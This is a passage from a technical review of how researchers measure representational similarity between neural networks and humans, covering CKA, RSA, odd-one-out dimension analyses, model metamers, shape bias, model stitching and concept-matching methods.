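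√( PR(*X*) / (*n* − 1) ),

where PR is again the participation ratio and *n* the number of items. With 1,001 items and a participation ratio of 10, the limit is 0.1. The distorted representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are items, so this extreme case can't occur in a layer with few units.

Different training objectives can produce this kind of distortion. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns to give related inputs similar patterns. With enough data, two established objectives led to the same order of distances, but the two sets of distances were related by a curve like the one above, so CKA stayed below 1 however much data the models received.

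### How common and how harmless these changes are

Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the transformations they study may never arise in many applications, and say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that uses it. They are mainly concerned about models whose training the researcher did not control, such as downloaded ones.

Shi and colleagues tested how much of the difference between real models comes from distortions that preserve the order of distances. They compared 136 pairs of pretrained models, each a vision model and a language model. A straight-line rescaling of the distances accounted for some of the difference within each pair. For the median pair, allowing any increasing curve explained only a further 0.04% of the difference in the middle layers and 0.12% in the last. Such distortions therefore can't explain a low CKA between these models.

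Results cited in *Contravariance Theory* also suggest that task-irrelevant differences don't usually dominate similarity scores. Across a large collection of networks, scores from a form of linear regression that ignores these differences correlated at 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA. But many of those networks had random filters and performed poorly, so the correlations may not hold for networks that do a task equally well.

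Trained models sometimes perform similarly despite a low similarity score. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared models that represent the structure of crystals. The CKA between the final layers of ORB v2, a transformer, and MACE, which uses a different design, was below 0.4, but linear readouts from the two predicted some properties about equally well. This is weaker evidence than an exact construction, because equal accuracy on a few properties doesn't mean the models compute the same function.

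Ordinary training may also remove some of the freedom. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours solutions like those in the table for which the similarity matrix is unique. Shi and colleagues tested this in a linear network that learned to reproduce its inputs. None of 48 pairs of training runs without weight decay reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite amount of data they tried, while pairs trained with it reliably reached that score with 4,096 or more examples.

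Low scores may also reflect differences that matter in ways accuracy doesn't show. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say that sensitivity to the position of the ring is not always a fault, since a researcher may want to know whether each unit responds to one feature or to a mixture. Braun and colleagues found a practical difference in how well networks tolerate noise in their weights.

Suppose a linear network has two inputs, cat or elephant and day or dusk, and passes each through its own hidden unit. Tripling the activity of the day–dusk hidden unit and dividing its output weight by three leaves the output unchanged, but the CKA between the two versions' hidden layers is only 0.78. If small random errors of the same typical size are added to all the weights in both versions, the average squared error in the output is about 2.8 times as large in the tripled version, because the larger activity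 magnifies errors in the output weights.

Braun and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks, the solutions least affected by noise in the weights are those with the smallest hidden activity and output weights. These solutions all have the same similarity matrix, so a low RSA or CKA score against one of them can indicate that the other network is more sensitive to this noise.

The same argument doesn't work for generalisation or for noise in the inputs. Networks with almost arbitrary similarity matrices can generalise as well as any other solution to the same training task and be as robust as possible to noisy inputs. The nonlinear digit classifiers behaved similarly. Versions with rescaled, duplicated or unused hidden units lost accuracy faster than the original when noise was added to the weights, but without that noise they made no more errors on new images.

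## What lies behind measured agreement between people and models

Human–model similarity scores can be high for the wrong reason or low for a harmless one, so some researchers look for the properties behind them. A person and a model may rely on different features, as when the person sorts animals by outline and the model sorts them by fur. They may also respond to the same features but weight them differently, as when both register colour but it rarely decides the model's choices. Reweighting a model's representation can correct a difference in weighting, but it can't add a feature the model never computed.

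### Splitting one correlation into dimensions

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, treated a neural network as a participant in the odd-one-out task. They used the 4.7 million human choices over 1,854 objects that Hebart and colleagues had collected. For the network, they used VGG-16, the design that Dujmović and colleagues trained on planted pixels. They showed it 24,102 photographs of the same objects, 13 of each, and recorded the activity in the last layer before the output. They then derived the network's choices on 20 million random triplets from this activity, using dot products instead of cosine similarity to find the closest pair.

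They then fitted each set of choices with the kind of model Zheng and colleagues had used. The fitting procedure started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that almost no object needed, leaving 68 for people and 70 for the network. The network's 70 dimensions explained 84% of the variance in its similarities between images, and the 68 human dimensions explained 91% of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data. Both sets came from the same task and fitting procedure, so the researchers could compare them dimension by dimension.

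The overall RSA correlation between people and VGG-16 was a moderate 0.55, which means the two similarity matrices share about 30% of their variance. An ordinary RSA study would stop there, but Mahner and colleagues also found the best-matching network dimension for each human one. The closest pairs correlated at about 0.80, and correlations declined gradually across the rest.

They also rebuilt the network's similarity matrix by adding its best-matched dimensions one at a time, and needed 40 of them to reach 95% of the structure that the network shared with people. The agreement therefore did not come from a few strong dimensions alone, although similarity scores can depend heavily on such dimensions.

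But a correlation of 0.80 still leaves 36% of the variance unshared, and the images that account for it show how matched dimensions differed. One well-matched pair looked like an "animal" dimension in both systems. The human dimension was high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for things that weren't animals, including cages and mesh. Animals often appear behind wire in photographs, so the network may have learned a shortcut, though this is a guess. In another pair, the human dimension was high for string-like things, while the network's was also high for other objects that may have resembled string only in being thin and curved.

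Standard ways of inspecting the network had not exposed these mismatches. Mahner and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that drove each dimension, generated images that maximised it, and edited photographs, for instance by turning a white toilet black. All three methods seemed to confirm the labels people had given the dimensions. But these methods mostly show what a dimension responds to strongly, and many of those images scored high for both people and VGG-16. The mismatches became visible only in images that scored high for one and low for the other.

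### Semantic dimensions in people and visual ones in the network

Two experts looked at the top images for each dimension and labeled it semantic, visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Semantic dimensions, such as "food-related", concern what a thing is or what people know about it, and visual ones, such as "green" or "round", concern how it looks. Semantic dimensions dominated the human set, while visual and mixed ones dominated VGG-16's.

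The two experts agreed on 82% of dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. All three worked in the researchers' laboratory. To check their judgments, Mahner and colleagues tried to predict each dimension from word vectors learned only from text, reasoning that text should predict "food-related" better than "green". These predictions separated the human dimensions the raters had called semantic from those they had called visual with up to 90% accuracy, which supports the raters' labels.

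It is less clear that this check supports the contrast between people and networks. Mahner and colleagues say in the published article that it showed a similar pattern of visual bias, but in the supplement to their 2024 preprint they describe "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks" on this measure.

A further experiment ruled out one simpler explanation, that people chose by meaning only because the instructions told them to focus on the object. New participants judged 300 triplets, some with the usual instructions and others told to consider the whole image. Choices agreed about as well across the two groups as within the group given the usual instructions (0.872 against 0.874).

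Because VGG-16 is an old network, the raters also judged dimensions from ResNet-50, DenseNet, a network trained without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. The dimensions from all four reflected visual properties more than people's did, but CLIP's bias was smaller. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the last one. Richer training and processing in later layers both seem to bring a network closer to the human pattern.

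*Universal dimensions of visual representation* also suggests that networks' semantic dimensions are not specific to one design. It examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and training tasks and found that some recur across networks, including dimensions that encode high-level semantic properties.

Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may recognise objects mainly by how they look and draw on meaning when they judge similarity. If so, the odd-one-out task compares a late stage of human thought with a network built for recognition, which is an earlier stage.

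### Identical choices for different reasons

A person and a network can make the same choice while relying on different dimensions. To find such cases, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from the fitted model and measured how much the probability of the choice changed. They treated the dimension whose removal changed the probability most as the main reason for the choice.

Suppose people and a network are each shown photographs of a parrot in a cage, a hamster in a cage and a teapot. Suppose also that the fitted dimensions for people give both animals 2 for "animal" and 0.5 for "mesh", while those for the network give them 0.5 for "animal" and 2 for "mesh", and that the teapot has 0 for everything. In both systems, the similarity of parrot and hamster is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.25, and the teapot's similarity to each animal is 0. The probability of choosing the teapot as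 the odd one out is therefore the same in both, exp(4.25) / (exp(4.25) + 2), or 0.97.

| Dimension removed | Probability for people | Probability for the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Animal | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Mesh | 0.96 | 0.39 |

People and the network make the same choices, and their similarity matrices match, but people pair the animals because they are animals, while the network pairs them because of the wire. An empty birdcage would reveal the difference, because the network would group it with the animals and people would not.

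Mahner and colleagues ran the test on 10 million real triplets. They report that "a sizable fraction" of choices were the same in people and VGG-16 despite strong differences in the representations behind them. Semantic dimensions decided an even larger share of human choices than their number would suggest, so the contrast between meaning and appearance was sharper here than in the ratings. All these cases count as agreement in studies that tally matching choices and in the RSA scores built on them.

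The test removes dimensions from a model fitted to the choices, not from the network itself. It identifies the best available summary of why a system chose as it did, and a different set of dimensions could lead to a somewhat different explanation.

### Language models lean the other way

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar analysis to two early chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the photographs. Each answered about 4.7 million odd-one-out questions, and Du and colleagues fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers to match the number that Hebart and colleagues had found for people.

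Of the 66 dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. That threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 means only 16% shared variance. Some dimensions matched almost one to one, but others split or merged. For instance, people's "animal-related" and "disgusting" dimensions corresponded to a single "insect-related" one in Gemini. ChatGPT separated wild animals from livestock, and frozen treats from hot drinks, where people used broader groups.

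ChatGPT and Gemini both had more semantic dimensions than people did, the opposite of VGG-16's bias. They also lacked the human dimensions for specific colours, such as red and black. In one triplet, people chose by redness, while a language model chose by whether the objects were protective. ChatGPT had only object names and definitions, so it could not have known the colours in the photographs. Gemini could see the photographs, and it had dimensions for shape and crowding that ChatGPT lacked.

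These differences hardly show in some overall measures. When Du and colleagues used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories, accuracy was 83% with ChatGPT's dimensions and 87% with people's. When they used regression to predict brain responses to another set of photographs, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 90% as well as the human ones. With RSA, which was more sensitive, the figure was about 60%. But Du and colleagues had to estimate every dimension for the new photographs from CLIP's features, which may have made the three systems look more alike than they are.

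Other researchers can also leave out the details when they cite the result. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, count the study as evidence that people and models share a common structure. They mention its interpretable dimensions and their "strong alignment" with human ones, but not the missing colours.

Later language models show some of the same pattern. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model, to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions fell short of the human ceiling of about 68%, and the model diverged from people on visual dimensions.

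*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models with human judgments of 128 objects. Instruction tuning clearly raised a model's agreement with people, while its number of parameters mattered little. Instruction-tuned models also placed members of the same category closer together. Their higher scores may therefore come largely from sharper categories, which provide little evidence about the features used within a category. The main results are overall scores, so they don't show whether this is the case.

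### Features that models have but use less

Several results suggest that much of the gap between people and models comes from how strongly they weight features. In a 2022 comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices (*r* = 0.10). But a linear transformation learned from some of those choices substantially raised agreement on new images and on two other sets of human judgments. The transformation could only strengthen, weaken or mix features the networks already represented.

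After this step, networks matched people well on choices that depended on food or animals. So although the "animal" dimension that dominates a network's similarities also responds to cages, the network may contain a cleaner animal signal that a linear readout can find. Agreement remained weak for royal and sports-related objects, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet, so these networks may lack some features that people use.

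In *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let the weights change with context. One triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With fixed weights, their model picked the dog as the odd one out, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. People who saw the triplet alongside a picture of a deer picked the canoe, and so did a version of the model that adjusted its weights to the deer. Adjusting the weights to context raised accuracy by up to 15% over fixed weights, in three current kinds of vision model and in versions already tuned to human judgments.

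In both studies, the researchers learned the new weights from human choices. The gains show that the networks contain the necessary information, but not that they use it as people do when the new weights aren't applied. A linear transformation can also amplify a very faint signal, so "different emphasis" may mean anything from a slightly weaker feature to one with almost no influence.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, argue that an overall correlation can understate agreement between people and models. They asked models to rate the visual similarity of 360 photographs of rocks, two at a time, and reduced each model's 64,620 ratings to an eight-dimensional map. They then rotated and stretched the map to fit a human one. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with people's at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess,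 but only 0.32 for red–green hue. When they allowed the GPT-4o map ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings had already reflected hue, spread over dimensions that the smaller map left out.

The correlation for hue varied most between models, from 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL to 0.09 for a version of CLIP and 0.01 for ResNet-50. The two low figures probably reflect low weight more than absence, because Hermann and Lampinen could easily read colour from untrained networks. The results also suggest that Gemini's missing colour dimensions were partly due to the task, since people and models can ignore hue more easily when sorting household objects than when comparing rocks. However, stretching the maps deliberately removes differences in emphasis, so the high correlations don't mean that the models weigh these properties as people do.

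Measured agreement also depends on how researchers probe the model. Du and colleagues built two similarity matrices for Qwen2-VL using the same 48 objects. The matrix based on the model's answers correlated with the human matrix at 0.70, while the one based on activity in its image-processing component correlated at 0.42.

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, the newer Qwen3-VL models agreed with people much more often when they reasoned in writing before answering. The last column of the table gives the result after further training on human choices with written explanations. The human ceiling was 68.7%.

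| Parameters | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Reasoning leaves each model's weights unchanged, so the gain of 12 to 18 percentage points must come from how the model uses what it has learned. Du and colleagues had suggested that prompts could bring models closer to people by pointing them to the right property, such as "red". But when the prompt named the dimension that mattered most to people in each triplet, the 4-billion-parameter model's agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, so naming the feature was evidently not enough to make the model apply it as people do.

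The explanations used in training came from a language model that had been given the dimension that mattered most. Training on them taught Qwen3-VL to produce human-like reasons as well as human-like answers. Higher agreement after training doesn't establish that the stated reason determines the answer. Establishing that would require something like the pruning test on the trained model.

Agreement also depends on what is being judged. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o matched people on 47% of triplets showing materials, compared with 33% expected from guessing. This result doesn't show whether GPT-4o missed features that people used or ranked them differently.

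### Shape against texture

A cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues popularised in the late 2010s, uses crossed stimuli such as the cat with an elephant's skin to put shape and texture in direct opposition. Researchers ask a model to name the object and count how often the answer follows the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

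shape bias = *N*_shape / ( *N*_shape + *N*_texture ),

where the two counts are answers that match the shape's category and answers that match the texture's.

Shape bias measures how often a network follows shape rather than texture, counting only answers that match one of the two. A network with a shape bias of 30% follows shape in 30% of those answers, so it must represent shape to some extent. Mahner and colleagues found "round", "boxy" and "tube-shaped" dimensions in VGG-16, even though networks of this type tend to classify by texture. Because the formula ignores answers that match neither cue, a network that follows shape on 600 of 1,000 pictures and texture on 300 has the same bias, 67%, as one that follows shape on 60 and texture on 30 and gets the other 910 wrong.

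In recent work, language again makes models more like people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image classifiers on small photographs with conflicting shapes and textures. Standard models mostly followed texture, while those trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

A model's shape bias can rise without the model getting better at recognising shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment that removed the misleading texture from the background of the test pictures and left the object's outline intact. The models' shape bias rose, although neither the models nor the shapes had changed. The rise was as large as the one other models gained from training on pictures with altered textures, a standard way to encourage networks to use shape.

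The pictures can also fail to separate shape from texture. In some examples from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the added "texture" included outlines from its source image. A model that followed those outlines would count as relying on texture.

Commercial systems that recognise objects very well may not process shape as people do. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes clinical vision tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems excelled at naming objects but did badly at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. They may therefore recognise familiar objects with less precise information about shape than people have, although the tests don't show what they use instead.

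### Images that a model treats as identical

Stronger evidence of different features comes from model metamers, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same activity at some stage of a model. To make one, researchers record a network's activity for a natural image, then start from noise and adjust the pixels until the activity matches. If people can't recognise the result, the network has by that stage discarded information that people need to recognise the image. Reweighting that stage's features can't recover the information, because both images produce the same activity there.

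In 2023 Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues reported that metamers from the late stages of vision and hearing models were often completely unrecognisable to people. Changes to the models made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the models did. Other models often failed to recognise them too, so part of each model's insensitivity was specific to that model and not required by the task. A model's score on standard comparisons with brains did not predict how recognisable its metamers were.

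Ordinary RSA can't reveal this kind of difference because its test items are natural images. Two systems may show the same pattern of similarities among those images and still differ in which other images they can't tell apart. The 2023 experiments predate current multimodal models, which may be insensitive to different features.

A network that ignores the arrangement of an object's parts may be a poor model of what people see and still resemble some of the brain's visual areas. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Jagadeesh and Gardner compared people's odd-one-out choices with similarities in networks and in the activity of visual areas. Both the networks and the brain activity distinguished an image from one of a different category, but neither distinguished natural images from scrambled synthetic ones.

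## Tests that separate shared features from matching scores

Researchers generally test for false agreement by finding a situation in which systems that rely on different features would respond differently. For example, people and VGG-16 seemed to share an "animal" dimension, but Mahner and colleagues found differences when they looked at images that scored high for one and low for the other. To test for false disagreement, researchers check whether a difference that lowers the score affects what the systems can do.

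### Changing the test images

Crossed stimuli, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, prevent one feature from serving as a proxy for another. Researchers can also build a crossed set by selecting ordinary photographs. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* describes 54 photographs of objects that Bracci and Op de Beeck chose from six categories. Each object is very similar in shape to an object from another category, so shape is a poor guide to category.

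*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks represent categories or only the shapes that usually go with them, using two image sets that separate shape from category. The networks represented category independently of shape, most strongly in the final fully connected layer of every design tested. The method also works on people. The study included human brain scans, and *Representations of dissociated shape and category in deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) describes using people's ratings of shape and category.

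Researchers can rarely cross features perfectly in photographs, but crossing them imperfectly still helps. If two systems each respond to a single feature, reducing the correlation between those features from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers CKA from 0.81 to 0.09. A greater weakness is that crossing protects only against confounds the researcher has thought of. For example, colour could still correlate with category in a set balanced for shape and category.

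Another approach is to remove one feature, as Dujmović and colleagues did when they took the planted pixels out of their test images. If the score drops, the feature probably contributed to it. But removal can also make an image unfamiliar, and that alone may lower the score. And if two features carry the same information, removing one may leave the score unchanged because the system can use the other.

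Researchers can also search for informative images without first guessing the confound. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed finding or synthesising images on which two models disagree, then showing them to people. Suppose one model compares animals by outline and another by biological class. Given a dog, a cat and a shark, both models pick the shark as the odd one out. Given a dolphin, a shark and a dog, the first picks the dog and the second picks the shark, so a person's choice is evidence for one model over the other.

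*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied this idea to whole similarity matrices. It compared human judgments of faces with six VGG-16 networks trained on different tasks and images. Choosing faces for which the networks' predictions differed made it easier to identify the correct model, especially when the data were noisy. On these faces, one network matched people significantly better than the other five. It had learned to recover the settings of the computer model that generated each face. A second set of synthesised faces gave the same result.

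However, the winner is only the best of the six networks. If all six share a shortcut that people don't use, the search won't favor images that expose it.

### Comparing several scores

When a measure overlooks weak components, adding a second measure can help, but using better images doesn't. Cloos and colleagues found that in one set of recordings, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Computing CKA after finding a high Procrustes score would therefore have added little information. A high CKA score with a much lower Procrustes score is more informative, because it suggests that the systems match mainly in their strongest components.

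Linear regression without safeguards against overfitting followed the same pattern as CKA. When the regression was regularised and tested on task conditions left out of the fit, its score could vary independently of the Procrustes score, so it can add separate information. But even this score could approach 1 at some settings when the artificial data lacked task information present in the monkeys' brain activity.

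Researchers can use this approach on human judgments too, once a fitted model has turned people's choices into coordinates. But it doesn't help with second-order confounds, because they raise both CKA and Procrustes scores.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests something that RSA and CKA leave out, whether one network can use another's activity. A researcher joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B:

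*F*(*x*) = *T*_B( *S*( *R*_A(*x*) ) ).

Here *R*_A is the part of network A before the join, *T*_B is the part of network B after it, and *S* is a connecting layer, usually a linear map plus a constant. Training adjusts only *S*. If the combined network *F* performs about as well as network B, networks A and B count as compatible at that layer.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to train *S*. Direct matching trains *S* to reproduce B's activity for each image. Task loss matching trains *S* so that the combined network's final output is correct, or the same as B's. Task loss matching worked better. For ResNet-20 networks trained from different random weights, even the worst join kept 80% of the receiving network's accuracy, and most kept close to 100%.

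Stitching is good at detecting false disagreement between networks. If two networks differ only because a unit is three times as active in one of them, *S* can divide that activity by three. Csiszárik and colleagues found that networks could work well together despite differences in their CKA scores.

Model stitching is much worse at catching false agreement. The simplest example in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) uses handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify by digit while the colour varied at random, and another by colour while the digit varied at random. On images where digit and colour matched, the colour network's early layers worked with the digit network's later layers at every join tested. The combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

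The colour network might still have represented the digits without using them. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain colours, with no digits, and stitched it into one trained on grey digits. They then tried less closely related systems, including random numbers arranged in one cluster per category. The table shows accuracy for the plain-colour network at every join and for the others only at the join just before the final classifier.

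| Source of the activity | Receiving network | Accuracy when stitched | Receiving network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain colours | Grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Network trained on photographs | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random numbers | Photographs | 100% | 76.1% |
| Texture-biased photograph network | Photographs with altered textures | 74.3% | 60.2% |
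| Network trained on altered textures | Photographs | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues think most of these stitches worked because the categories already formed separate clusters. The connecting layer only had to move each cluster to where the receiving network would give the right answer. When the researchers spread out the random clusters, stitching accuracy fell. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on.

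In these harder tests, the connecting layer learned a task that the receiving network had never been trained on. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual procedure, which the first colour experiment followed. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because there may be no suitable linear map or training may not have found one.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error of a stitched network. Stitching is therefore not fully independent of CKA, and a confound that raises CKA may also make stitching easier.

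### Stitching that accounts for what a network ignores

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) addresses the failure by testing which image changes have little effect on each network. For each training image, Athanasiadis and colleagues make a model metamer, a synthetic image that produces almost the same activity in network A at the join as the original does. They then train the connecting layer to reproduce network B's response to these synthetic images, and test the combined network on ordinary images.

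Suppose A classifies cats by a coloured pixel and B classifies them by their shape. A synthetic image can keep the pixel but leave out the cat, so A's activity hardly changes while B no longer responds as it would to a cat. The connecting layer learns to map A's "cat" activity to B's response to the synthetic image, so the combined network gives the wrong response to a real cat. If A and B ignored the same changes, the layer would learn a map that also worked for real photographs.

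Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four networks into the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a version trained from different random weights, one first trained without labels, and one that relied on a coloured pixel. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the classifier when joined at deep layers. With the new method, agreement fell more sharply from each network to the next, and quickly reached chance for the pixel network.

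This worked only when the connecting layer learned from B's responses. When it learned from the original labels, the pixel network seemed compatible again, because the training didn't depend on how B responded to the synthetic images.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that standard networks were functionally similar to robust networks, which are trained to resist adversarial images (images with small changes designed to fool a classifier). The new method instead showed differences between the two groups and more similarity among the robust networks.

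A low score still doesn't prove that two networks rely on different main features. Standard networks often develop their own insensitivities, which could explain why even the version with different random weights lost agreement. Athanasiadis and colleagues also note that they had no independent measure of functional similarity and tested only image classifiers.

### Feeding human brain activity into a network

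Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, applied a form of stitching to human brain data. They learned a linear map from brain scans to the activity of a layer in VGG-16. They then replaced that layer's activity with the mapped brain activity and checked whether the network correctly classified the object the person had seen.

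Sexton and Love found that every visual area they tested, including V1, the earliest, worked best when connected to a late layer. Earlier studies based on correlations had matched early brain areas with early layers and late areas with late ones. Sexton and Love suggest that later areas send category information back to earlier ones, where it accounts for little of the overall activity.

Smith and colleagues' experiments suggest a less interesting explanation, that late layers work with almost any activity in which the categories are well separated. But Sexton and Love's map also worked for some categories left out of its training, such as horses. A map that had only learned where to send each training category could not be expected to work for new ones. Stitching studies could also test left-out categories, though a second-order confound might still produce a good result if the new category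 fell in the matching position in both systems.

The test also works in only one direction, because a researcher can feed a person's brain activity into a network but can't replace part of the person's visual processing with the network's activity.

### Do regrouped units count as different features?

A different criticism of RSA and CKA concerns how a network divides work among its units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained some networks normally and others with an extra penalty that grouped units by the digit to which they responded most, made responses within each group more alike, and pushed the groups apart. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

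To measure the regrouping, they treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to the images. Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares the arrangement of these points in two networks:

GW² = min over π of Σ |*C*_X(*i*, *i*′) − *C*_Y(*j*, *j*′)|² π(*i*, *j*) π(*i*′, *j*′).

*C*_X(*i*, *i*′) is the distance between two units in one network, *C*_Y(*j*, *j*′) the distance between two units in the other, and π matches the units of the two networks as well as possible. Bertram and colleagues converted the distance to a similarity score with a maximum of 1. They trained 20 networks of each kind from different random seeds and scored them relative to the normally trained ones.

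| Measure | Normal training | With the grouping penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the Gromov–Wasserstein score changed significantly. In a separate series, a much stronger penalty lowered RSA to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, so those measures were at least somewhat sensitive to the training change.

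RSA and CKA ignore many forms of regrouping by design. The table below shows how two networks, each with four units, respond to cats and elephants by day and at dusk.

| Photograph | Grouped units | Spread-out units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat by day | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1.41, 0 |
| Cat at dusk | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 0, 1.41 |
| Elephant by day | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 0, −1.41 |
| Elephant at dusk | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1.41, 0 |

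In the grouped network, two units respond to the animal and two to the time of day. In the other network, one unit responds to the animal, one to the time of day, and two to mixtures of both. The distances between the photographs' representations are the same in both networks, so RSA and CKA are both 1. These scores reflect real agreement, because both representations vary with the same two features, and a weighted sum of the units recovers either feature from either network.

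The grouping can still matter when units are deleted. Deleting the first two units from the grouped network removes all information about the animal, while any two units in the spread-out network are enough to recover both features. A researcher who wants to know which units carry out a computation therefore needs more than RSA or CKA. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that these measures were never intended to show that two networks have the same internal circuits.

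Evidence that regrouping affected the digit networks' behaviour is limited. On heavily blurred digits, average accuracy was 28.2% with the penalty and 31.8% without it. This difference was significant in the average but not at any single level of blur. The penalty also made units more selective and changed their connections, so the regrouping may not have caused the difference. No one has yet tested the Gromov–Wasserstein measure against known circuit differences between models and brains.

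This test needs responses from individual units, so researchers can't apply it to people's similarity judgments or to brain scans, in which each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. Bertram and colleagues could use it on recordings from individual neurons in mice.

### Matching individual concepts

Breaking a representation into parts can show which features two systems share. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, did this by cutting images into patches and recording a network's activity for each. They approximated the activity matrix as

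*A* ≈ *UW*,

where each row of *W* is a pattern of activity, called a concept, and each column of *U* gives one concept's strength across the patches. They then used linear regression to predict those strengths from a second network's activity. A correlation near 1 means that the second network contains the information needed to recover the concept.

One test of the method compared two networks with a known difference. The first learned that a pink square often appeared on images of the common eider, a duck. The second was trained with the square placed at random on half of all images, so it learned to ignore the square. Both classified about 34% of bird images correctly. The second network's activity could not predict the first network's pink-square concept (similarity near 0), but it predicted two other concepts well.

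Kondapaneni and colleagues applied the method to ordinary photographs and found that a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer lacked. Predictions of this concept from the transformer were too high for images dominated by weight plates and too low for images of people around gym equipment. They looked for these errors because two concepts can share the same top images and still be unrelated across the rest.

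The results depend on how well the decomposition fits each network. A successful prediction shows only that the information is present in the second network, not that the network uses it. A concept that a linear regression misses could still be present in a nonlinear form.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two goals that researchers often treat as one. Translation means that one model's concepts can reconstruct another model's activity. Concept consistency means that the concepts match one to one. They tested both on three vision models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe activity using a few active concepts from a large dictionary.

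| What the autoencoders learned besides reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The two goals are equivalent in theory if reconstruction is perfect and different combinations of concepts always produce different activity. Sparse autoencoders don't guarantee these conditions, and in practice, training for one goal did not reliably achieve the other. A good translation between two models is therefore weak evidence that they represent the same concepts.

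Matching only the overall distribution of concepts also failed, with a consistency score of 0. This is like knowing that two models each have a concept active in 5% of images, but not whether they are the same images. Adding known pairs for 1% of the data to the combined training raised the score to 0.80.

Dhimoila and colleagues also asked people to look at the top images for a concept in one model and choose the matching set from another. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for well-aligned concepts as for poorly aligned ones. But Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that top images can hide mismatches elsewhere. The matching task also tested only whether people could recognise a match between models, not whether they had the same concept themselves.

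Researchers can compare people and models one dimension at a time, as Mahner and colleagues did with dimensions fitted to odd-one-out choices. The human dimensions come from a model of people's choices, so they may not correspond to separate features in the brain.

### Changing one feature at a time

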